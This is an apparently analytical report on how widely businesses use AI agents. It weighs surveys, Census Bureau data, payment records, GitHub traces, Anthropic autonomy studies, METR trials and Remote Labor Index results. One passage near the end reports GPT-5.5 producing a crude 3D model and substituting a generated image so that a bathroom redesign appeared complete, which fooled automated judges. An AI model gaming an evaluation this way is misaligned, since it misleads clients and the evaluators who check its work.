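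| Gartner | Technology executives | **Agents** deployed | 2026 edition | 17% |
| McKinsey, from Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people at all levels in 97 countries | **Agents** in regular use beyond pilots | May to June 2026 | 40% (large), 22% (smaller) |
| KPMG | 204 leaders at US organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | **Agents** deployed | April to May 2026 | 53% |
| Genpact | 2,005 senior decision-makers at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | **Agents** in production | Published November 2026 | 79% |

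### What respondents count as an agent

The Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, so a plumber who had a chatbot write one advert and a bank that runs hundreds of agents would both answer yes. But every agent is an AI system, so the share of firms using agents can't be higher than the share using any AI. If US firms answered accurately, no more than a quarter of them were using agents in early November 2026.

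Big companies use AI more, but 79% looks high even for them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance were using AI of any kind around the end of 2025. Those are among the industries that use AI most. For 79% of large companies across 17 industries to have agents within a year, adoption must have grown very fast or respondents must have used the word "agent" loosely.

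Loose use of the word "agent" is at least part of the answer. Mills's *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (2026) reports that Elena Christopher, who led Genpact's research, said respondents might have counted chatbots or copilots as agents. The 79% also combines very different levels of use, with 27% using agents in isolated cases, 32% in some business functions and 20% broadly and consistently. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) notes that Genpact's announcement gave no more detailed threshold for "in production".

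KPMG's results have varied too much to describe a steady process of adoption. *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) reported a rise from 11% to 42% in two quarters. The figure was 26% the next quarter, according to *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), and 55% the quarter after. Large companies are unlikely to have installed agents, removed many of them and put them back within nine months. The 26% came from a sample of only 130 people, according to *AI at Scale* (2026), but chance alone would rarely cause a 16-point fall even in a sample that small. A change in who answered or how they understood the question is a more likely cause.

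In KPMG's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 62% of companies were "deploying or developing" agents, according to *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026). That 62% would include a company that is still developing its first agent and has not adopted one yet.

### Counting firms or counting workers

Survey results can differ widely even when the surveys all ask about AI in general. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares estimates from late 2025. The Census Bureau estimated that about 18% of US firms used AI, while the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used it.

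The first figure weights every firm equally, while the second gives more weight to firms with more employees. Suppose a town has one factory with 91 workers, which uses AI, and nine self-employed traders, who don't. Then 10% of the town's businesses use AI, but 91% of its workers are at a business that does. American employment is similarly concentrated in large firms. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers.

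Allen thinks differences in samples and units of analysis are probably the biggest reason for the gap. Weighting can't explain the whole gap. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census Bureau's results by employment, the share rises from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of a 60-point gap.

Other differences could explain the rest. The Census Bureau originally designed its question to capture substantial use, and Allen suggests that respondents may still read it that way. About a tenth of them don't know whether their business uses AI. Executives may know more, but they may also feel pressure to look up to date. Payment records, such as those of the company-card provider Ramp, avoid some of these problems by showing what businesses buy.

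Respondents can also answer yes when they use AI very little. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Allen reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025 and that 12% used it daily.

The choice of weights for a forecast about agents depends on the question. An estimate of how many workers agents might affect should weight firms by employment, but an estimate of how many businesses will need advice on running agents safely should count each firm equally, and most firms are tiny.

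### Large companies pull ahead

McKinsey gave respondents a definition of an agent close to the one used here and asked how far their organisations had got in adopting agents. It counted an organisation as "scaling" agents if it had moved beyond pilots to regular use in at least one business function, such as IT or marketing.

Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, the share who said their organisation was scaling agents rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026. At smaller organisations it stayed at about 22%. Most of the growth at large organisations seems to have come from those already trying agents, since the share experimenting or running pilots fell from 43% to 33%, while the share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%.

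An organisation counts toward the 40% if it regularly uses agents in just one function, so the figure does not mean that 40% of large companies run on agents. Even in IT, the function where agents are most common, only about 12% of all respondents reported scaling them.

The 13-point rise is too large to be due to chance alone, given the 595 respondents from large organisations in 2026. But the respondents chose to take part, several may work for the same company, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. The same biases probably affected both surveys, so the change between years is more reliable than either year's figure.

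In 2026, 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some of their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025. The share who credited it with at least 5% of profit and described its value as significant also stayed flat, at about 6%. But 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

Sanjeev Vohra, Genpact's technology chief, offered Mills one explanation. Before a company pays a supplier, one department raises an order, someone else confirms that the goods have arrived, and a finance team checks the paperwork. If an agent speeds up only the last check, the payment still has to wait for the first two steps. In Genpact's survey, 46% of executives said that trouble putting saved time to use was a barrier to getting measurable value.

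Agents could still be useful despite the 37% figure. It covers AI of every kind, and it counts how many organisations see any effect on profit, so it would stay the same if their gains doubled. Some benefits may also take more than a year to reach the accounts. Even so, Yotzov and colleagues found that 89% of executives saw no effect of AI on labour productivity at their firms over the previous three years, so it is hard to argue that large gains were already common.

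About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs had limited their use of AI, but nearly a third said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. That decision is better evidence of usefulness than a plan to invest, because those organisations gave up an alternative.

### Plans and outcomes

More than 60% of the organisations in Gartner's survey expected to deploy agents within two years. Whether to trust these expectations depends partly on how accurate similar ones have been.

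Respondents to McKinsey's survey overestimated how often AI would cut jobs. In 2025, 32% expected it to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% said that it had. Firms did much better at predicting their own use of AI a few months ahead. At the start of 2025, about 9% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they planned to be using AI within six months, and Allen found that actual use at the end of June was close to that. A plan to deploy agents within two years covers a longer period and is vaguer, and one small pilot would fulfil it.

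### The slowdown of September 2025

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of Census Bureau data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". AI use at firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14% early in the summer to about 12% by the end of August.

Journalists treated the fall as a possible turning point. Gizmodo's *AI Use at Large Companies Is in Decline, Census Bureau Says* cited the website Futurism's observation that the drop was the largest since the survey began asking about AI in 2023. The article suggested that AI might be "a trendy bauble" and that talk of a bubble might soon become more relevant, but it also noted that use had risen slightly at smaller companies.

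The evidence for a turn was weak. In late 2025 each survey drew about 20,000 responses, but only 440, or about 2%, came from firms that large. If those firms were a simple random sample, chance could easily move a single result by three percentage points in either direction. Apollo's chart averaged six surveys, which reduces the margin to a little over one point, so the fall may have been real. But the chart tracked seven sizes of firm over nearly two years, so at least one line was likely to dip noticeably at some point by chance.

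Simon Willison, the programmer who had looked into AI.com's imitation of OpenClaw, updated the chart a year later. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports a figure of 40.7% for the same group of large firms in early October 2026.

Reported AI use at large firms more than tripled, but the Census Bureau had changed the question, so actual use may have grown less. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use in "any of its business functions". According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the original wording was not meant to cover simple tasks such as drafting emails.

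Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that the share of firms reporting that they use AI jumped from about 10% to about 18% in November 2025, when the survey question's wording changed. The new question counted more uses of AI, so the share could rise without any firm changing what it did. Suppose that 12 of 100 firms use AI to make their products and another 18 use it only for emails and book-keeping. The old question would find 12% using AI, and the new one would find 30%.

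Multiplying the old figures by 1.8 would not reliably join the two series, because the effect of the new wording varied too much. Allen found that it raised measured use by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, where many firms presumably used AI in the office but not on the factory floor. Nobody knows the right multiplier for large firms, because their use may also have changed between the last old survey and the first new one.

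Figures within the new series can be compared with each other. Willison's chart shows the share for large firms rising from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, and in Kent Applied's table the share for all firms rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October. The 2025 dip was therefore not the start of a long decline. Large firms may still have paused or cut back for a few months in the summer and autumn of 2025, but we can't tell from later figures whether they did.

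Anyone who took the dip for the start of the hype cycle's trough would have been wrong about AI in general. Forecasters extrapolate from this series, but neither version of the question can show what happened to the use of agents. In the new figures, only about a quarter of US firms with at least 20 employees were using any AI in October 2026. For half of such firms to use agents every week by 2031, agents alone would have to become about twice as common as all AI is now.

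### Renaming AI in the questionnaire

The Census Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 because a presidential order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The bureau now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". A business owner who skipped the text in brackets might reasonably think the question was about something far more advanced than a chatbot and answer no.

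So far few seem to have done so. Kent Applied's table shows 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new one. Use had been growing by about half a point per survey since July, so without the change the figures might have been 25.1% and 25.6%. The new name may have lowered the figures by less than a point, but sampling error could also explain a gap that small. The Census Bureau replaced its list of examples at the same time, so even a clear change would not have shown that the name was responsible.

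### Letting agents act without review

A business's trust in agents can fall even as its use of them grows. The technology publication VentureBeat asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let agents change live systems after automated checks, without human review. In July 2026, 75% either allowed this for some changes or were working towards it within a year. In August, that share was down to 56%, and the share expecting to keep human approval had risen from 20% to 42% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

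Only 32% allowed unreviewed changes in August. The other 24% were still building systems that would permit them, so part of the fall may reflect firms cancelling plans rather than withdrawing permissions.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. They were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and they were not the same people as in July. A larger share had the final say over buying AI, which should have raised the figure rather than lowered it, because in July such buyers were more willing than the rest to go without review. Among these buyers alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

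The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools also went from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies seldom take up new software that quickly, which suggests that the two groups differed in some other way. The fall in trust is therefore weak evidence of a change across businesses generally, though it is worth checking in later surveys.

The evidence that trust is low is stronger than the evidence that it fell suddenly. In Genpact's *92% of Executives Say Agentic AI Will Fundamentally Change Business Operations* (2026), only 22% of organisations were comfortable giving agents broad autonomy. In a survey covering 25 countries, the Indian IT company TCS (2026) found that 10% of organisations let agents carry out decisions without human approval across multiple functions or business areas. Businesses have practical reasons for caution. Among VentureBeat's respondents who test AI before release,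 61% had seen at least one agent or other AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year.

### The claim that 95% of companies get nothing

The best-known pessimistic figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that MIT's NANDA project released in the summer of 2025. Its main finding was that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. News reports often turned this into a 95% failure rate for pilots. Gizmodo cited both the study and the dip in the Census Bureau's figures as signs of trouble.

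The NANDA researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. They estimated that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. They counted a tool as successful if users or executives judged that it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

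Critics objected that the 95% includes every organisation that never tried such a tool. If 20 organisations in 100 ran a pilot and five succeeded, the success rate among those that tried was 25%. The figure also leaves out general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which 40% of organisations had put into use, according to the same report. The researchers relied on interviews rather than company accounts, so an organisation that had not measured its return could look the same as one that had none.

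Some critics also pointed to a conflict of interest. NANDA develops technology for connecting AI agents, and its report recommended agents that remember and learn as the way to join the successful 5%. NANDA therefore had a reason to be pessimistic about existing tools and optimistic about agents.

Later surveys do not support a figure anywhere near 95%, although they are also self-reported. In McKinsey's survey, 37% reported some effect on profit, and executives in Genpact's survey estimated that 49% of the AI projects they had funded in the past two years had delivered the expected value. A 25% success rate for pilots of specialised tools in early 2025 is still low, but it is more plausible than either the 95% headline figure or the 79% of companies that now report having agents in production.

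## What usage and payment records show

Project histories, AI model companies' logs and company-card payments record what people did, so they avoid some of the problems of asking executives whether they have agents. But each source covers only people who leave that kind of record, and several come from companies that sell AI. The records show heavy use of agents in programming, usually with a person nearby, and much less elsewhere.

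### Traces of agents in code

Coding agents often leave traces in the projects they change. For *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues searched about 128,000 GitHub projects for traces of 63 agents.

Some files in a software project can indicate that its programmers use an agent. A Claude Code user, for example, may add a file called CLAUDE.md that explains how to run the project's tests, and the agent reads it at the start of each session. Robbes and colleagues searched each project for such file names. They also searched the project's list of files excluded from the shared copy, because some programmers use an agent but keep its instructions to themselves.

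Other signs are in the project's history. Each saved change, or commit, lists its author, and Claude Code normally adds itself as a co-author. Codex doesn't, but its pull requests often have a recognisable label or branch name. Robbes and colleagues counted commits in these pull requests as AI-assisted if the pull request's author had made them.

The researchers checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand, and no more than about 2% of the matches in any group were clearly wrong. They had already dropped ambiguous clues such as CONVENTIONS.md, a file name that one agent's website recommends but many teams use for ordinary coding rules.

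By this method, at least 22% of the projects had used a coding agent by late February 2026. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), repeated the count in early April and added a sample of newer projects.

| | Older projects | Projects created after August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects examined | 127,670 | 12,794 |
| Any sign of a coding agent (conservative estimate) | 26% | 72% |
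| More than a fifth of commits AI-assisted, among projects with agent files | 21% | 41% |
| More than a fifth of commits AI-assisted, among all projects | About 5% | About 27% |

The follow-up describes the 41% as a share of all the new projects, but its detailed figures show that the 41% covers only those with agent files. The last row is a rough estimate for all projects, based on those figures. The last two rows are better evidence of adoption than the 72%, since a project counts toward the 72% after a single AI-assisted commit.

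The 72% probably also overstates how common agents are among all new projects. To enter the sample, a project needed at least 10 stars, 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, and the new projects had only about seven months to get there. Robbes and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds may favour projects that use agents. For example, if 300 of 1,000 new projects used agents, and half of those but only a tenth of the other 700 reached the thresholds in time, the sample would contain 150 projects with agents and 70 without. Agents would then appear in 68% of the sample but only 30% of all new projects.

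Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, with topic labels such as "ai-agents", "openclaw" and "claude-code". People who build add-ons for Claude Code are very likely to use it. One developer created more new projects with signs of agent use than Microsoft did. But agents also became more common within large companies. Robbes and colleagues found agent files in 31% of Microsoft's older projects and 63% of its 52 new ones, although Microsoft has its own coding agent to promote.

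Hidden use makes the estimates too low. A programmer can easily turn off Claude Code's co-author line, and some agents may never add one. The median commit with no sign of AI added 10 lines of code in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues doubt that people suddenly began writing so much more by hand, and suspect that agents wrote many of these commits. That is plausible, but the projects' ages could explain part of the difference, because a new project needs more new code, while many commits to an established one are small repairs.

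The older projects are a more reliable guide to growth, because the February and April counts cover nearly the same sample. The share with signs of agent use rose from 22% to 26% in about six weeks. However, a project would usually still count if its programmers had tried an agent and given it up.

### How long agents work alone

A commit may show that an agent helped, but not how closely anyone supervised the agent. Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

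The median length of these turns was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That threshold then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, or because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

Experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often, but they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it for around 10 sessions. Many seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

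Anthropic thinks these figures point to a deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. The longest turns lengthened steadily rather than jumping whenever Anthropic released a better model, which suggests that the increase came partly from users learning to trust abilities the models already had. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.

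The comparison with METR's estimate is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. METR's five hours is the time a person would need for the task, not the time the agent runs, and an agent might do five hours of human work in 20 minutes, well under the 45 minutes in Anthropic's data. METR's tests also had no real consequences, whereas a programmer at work has good reason not to leave a model alone with a job it has a 50% chance of failing. The steady lengthening of turns is better evidence, although improvements to Claude Code and more ambitious tasks could also explain it. OpenAI and the chief executive of Microsoft have argued that models can do more than people ask of them, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, but both companies benefit when customers hand over more work.

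If a large overhang exists, unsupervised use could grow quickly without any new model as people change their habits and settings. A forecaster who looked only at what models can do would miss that growth.

Anthropic also examined about a million tool calls, the individual actions of agents that its customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 125 actions a day would do something irreversible about once a day.

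A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions. The true share is probably lower, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions, and Claude sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when they did not. Anthropic also could not tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test, and it cannot observe agents that run on other companies' models.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions. The study excludes non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity, and agents are likely to have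 the most autonomy there.

The company-card provider Ramp looked for unattended work by examining businesses' AI use at weekends, which should be high if agents work around the clock. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. An even spread across the week would give Sunday about 14%. The latest share is close to Sunday's 6.5% of card transactions, and Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

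This is good evidence that few of Ramp's customers have large numbers of agents working nonstop, but weaker evidence that unattended work has declined. If total use had tripled over that period, Sunday use would have nearly doubled even as its share fell. Some unattended agents, such as one that answers business customers' questions, would also be busiest during office hours. The large share of OpenRouter traffic from agents is consistent with the Sunday figures, because an agent can use many tokens while its user watches.

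### What businesses pay for

Ramp's monthly AI index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as an adopter if it paid anything for an AI product that month. Benaich reports that 55.9% were adopters in September 2026, and Kharazian (2026) reports 56.8% for October in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

These figures are more than twice the Census Bureau's estimate of AI use among all US firms, even though the Census Bureau counts free tools and Ramp does not. Ramp's customers are probably unusual. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that the information industry, which includes software, has the highest adoption in Ramp's index, with finance close behind. If those industries make up a larger share of Ramp's customers than of all US businesses, Ramp's average will be too high for US businesses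 generally.

The index also leaves out AI features inside other software, so a business whose accounting package includes an agent might not count. Like the Census Bureau's survey, it does not separate agents from chatbots.

In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1% was about $10,200. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian notes that these are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If their investors stopped funding them, spending on AI could fall steeply while the share of businesses paying for it barely changed.

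### Revenue from agents

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%.

Falling prices can slow revenue growth even when growth in use has not slowed. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. According to Ramp, the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in one month. A customer whose bill stayed the same after a price cut of that size would be using about 27% more tokens.

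Anthropic's total includes revenue from chatbots as well as agents. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Claude Code's revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. Anthropic's total was then about $14 billion a year, so Claude Code provided roughly 18% of it. The share from all agents was probably higher, because other companies also pay Anthropic for the models that run their agents. Futurum Group warns that Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable with those of most software companies, partly because of how Anthropic counts sales through cloud providers.

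### Whether users stay

Revenue can rise even while many customers leave. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%. This measure usually compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier. Suppose ten customers each paid $100 a year ago. Six have left, and the other four now pay $2,250 each. The group's spending has risen from $1,000 to $9,000, so net revenue retention is 900%, even though 60% of the customers left.

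Over 12 months, about 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue, and roughly 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. If half of the smaller customers left, and their spending was typical of that group, revenue would fall by only about 13%.

The Microsoft study of Copilot CLI came closer to measuring retention, but it followed each new user for only two weeks. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Novices may therefore be more likely to give up on agents, but someone who abandons a session may come back the next day, and the sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, which is too few to follow people over time. Revenue and session counts can't show how many people keep using an agent for months.

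### Use outside programming

In Anthropic's February study, software engineering made up nearly half of tool calls, and no other field made up more than a few percent. These figures probably understate the share of agents' jobs that fall outside software engineering. A coding job might take 50 tool calls and a meeting reminder only two, so the coding job counts 25 times as much.

The later study found that people were using Claude Code for a wider range of work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Running and configuring software also grew, from 14% to 21%. Outside software jobs, the fastest-growing groups of users were in management, sales and law, although Anthropic could infer occupations in only about 70% of sessions. Some of the new users' work was also coding, as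 when a lawyer has an agent write a script to find missing clauses in contracts.

Chatbot figures can overstate how quickly use is spreading. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that tasks associated with computing jobs made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, and that use of the site had become more varied since November. This was partly because programmers had moved their work to Claude Code. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) groups ordinary chats with Cowork, the company's agent for office work, as "Claude conversations", so totals for that category cannot show how much office work people give to agents.

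People may use consumer agents for a different mix of tasks. Anthropic's February study cites Yang and colleagues (2025), who analysed usage data from the AI search company Perplexity and found that productivity and learning tasks dominated. The finding covers only one company's users and doesn't measure how common such agents are.

In Ramp's payment records, customer support's share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October 2026. Engineering teams accounted for 72% in October. Kharazian suggests that companies may be setting up customer service chatbots. Such a chatbot is an agent only if it can take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as answer questions. Because a few firms do most of the spending, a handful of large projects could have caused much of the rise.

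Use of agents has begun to spread beyond programming, but programmers still account for most of the use identifiable in these records. Other fields may adopt agents more slowly. A programmer can run tests to see whether an agent's code works, but Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. If a lawyer has to reread every contract that an agent has reviewed, the agent may save her little time.

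## What tests of agents' usefulness show

Programmers use agents heavily, but people can be wrong about whether something helps them. Eben Byers, for example, kept drinking radium water because he felt better. Researchers have tested whether AI does work worth keeping by timing programmers with and without it and by asking judges to compare agents' work with that of professionals. On one test of whole freelance projects, the highest success rate among agents rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Agents do less well at jobs without a clear brief.

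### Programmers who felt faster

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of them an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random which tasks they could use AI for, because they might otherwise have saved it for the tasks that suited it best.

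The programmers took 19% longer to finish jobs when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

Tools have changed so much since then that the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. But the gap between how fast users felt they worked and their measured speed is still a good reason to distrust users' impressions.

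METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took an estimated 4% less. The margins of error for both estimates include no effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once and could not easily say how long each task had taken.

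A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if programmers leave out some of their jobs. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs. AI cuts eight of them from 10 hours each to nine and a half, and the other two from 20 hours each to two. The total falls from 120 hours to 80, a saving of a third. If the programmer keeps the two 20-hour jobs out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5%.

METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026. That seems right, but its trial can't establish by how much. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied a far larger group and estimate that Microsoft engineers merged 24% more pull requests with coding agents. Those engineers chose whether to use an agent, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers accounted for other differences between users and non-users.

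Surveys give much higher figures. In May 2026 METR (2026) reported that the median respondent to its survey of AI use felt three times as fast with AI and thought it made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Looking back, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey covered different people, and value is not the same as speed, but the mismatch is a reason to discount the answers. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

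The programmers' refusal to work without AI may matter more for a forecast of adoption than exactly how much time it saves. People tend to keep using a tool they would hate to give up, at least until someone else has to pay for it and asks for results.

### The Remote Labor Index

METR's trials measured whether AI helps a person, while *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent can do the whole job. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, animated adverts, data analysis and video games. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

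An agent receives the client's brief and any files that came with it, such as a photograph of a ring to redesign. Three judges separately compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The judges agreed about 94% of the time.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720, out of a total of about $144,000. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

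Later agents did much better. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results up to mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the latest.

| When | Best agent | Projects completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, running in Cowork | 4.2% |
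| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models probably account for much of the rise, but the testers also improved the test conditions. By mid-2026 they were giving each agent up to 24 hours per project, access to more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The table therefore shows the combined effect of changes in models, software and spending. This is suitable for forecasting adoption because customers can buy all three.

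### What early failure predicts

In October 2025, the Remote Labor Index showed that agents were useless for most freelance work. A forecast that they would remain so would have held for about a year.

Early failure is a bad sign for a technology's future only if the cause is likely to last. No improvement could have made Radithor good for people, and expert systems stayed brittle throughout their boom. But corrupted files and eight-second videos turned out to be fixable.

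Rapid improvement is encouraging, but we can't tell from the table when it will stop. Fable 5.2 still failed on nearly six projects in ten, and those may be harder than the ones it completed. Four results are also too few to extrapolate reliably to 2031.

### When an agent becomes worth hiring

An agent that succeeds 41% of the time may be useful or useless, depending on what failure costs. Suppose a client can hire a freelancer for $200. The client could instead pay $50 for an agent to try the job, spend $20 worth of time checking the result, and hire the freelancer only if the agent has failed.

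| Agent's success rate | Average cost of trying the agent first |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $265 |
| 15.8% | $238 |
| 41.3% | $187 |

Trying the agent first saves money only if it succeeds more than 35% of the time, because $70 is 35% of $200. The large rise from 2.5% to 15.8% would not have changed this client's decision, but the rise to 41.3% would have. Demand could therefore stay low through years of progress and then grow quickly, which may be one reason surveys of firms have found so little effect on profits.

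The example assumes that the client can recognise bad work quickly. The index's judges took about 11 minutes per project, but they had a professional's version to compare with the agent's. A real client would not have one, and might accept a floor plan with the wrong measurements.

AI judges can't yet replace people in checking agents' work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models' work. The automated judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. One project required GPT-5.5 to redesign a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it from a 3D model. Its 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice, and AI judges are still poor at using 3D software.

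### Mistakes over many steps

If an agent can't recover from its errors, they build up over a long job, as they did for AutoGPT. Such an agent will complete a ten-step job about 60% of the time if it gets each step right 95% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the job about 90% of the time.

Developers can make an agent much more dependable by improving its ability to find and repair its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. Suppose an agent gets 5% of steps wrong at first but notices and fixes four out of five mistakes. Only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, so it completes ten steps correctly 90% of the time. Its chance of completing a 50-step job correctly is 61%, compared with 8% without these repairs.

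In its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so it had a second agent review each project as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised the work until the reviewer approved it or the money ran out. This improved the results. AI judges are too lenient to replace people, but even a reviewer that misses many faults can catch a corrupted file.

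An agent can't always repair its own mistakes. If it has misunderstood the brief, it may check its work against the same misunderstanding and find nothing wrong. Some steps also can't be undone, even if the agent notices the mistake.

On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success stayed level or rose slightly with the time a person had needed for the job, although the simple calculation also predicts that agents will do worse on longer jobs. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. The Center for AI Safety accepts that length is a good guide to difficulty in some fields, including coding. Across freelance work in general, the kind of work seems to matter more than its length.

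### Tidy tests and untidy jobs

Test projects are better defined and more self-contained than most jobs. Every project on the Remote Labor Index has a written brief that was enough for a professional to work from, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client or being part of a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests. They expected agents with higher scores to be more useful, but argued that even very high scores would not mean that agents could take over whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) was very impressed by the new model but pointed out that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

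Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested agents on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It marked the results against the standards it applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes.

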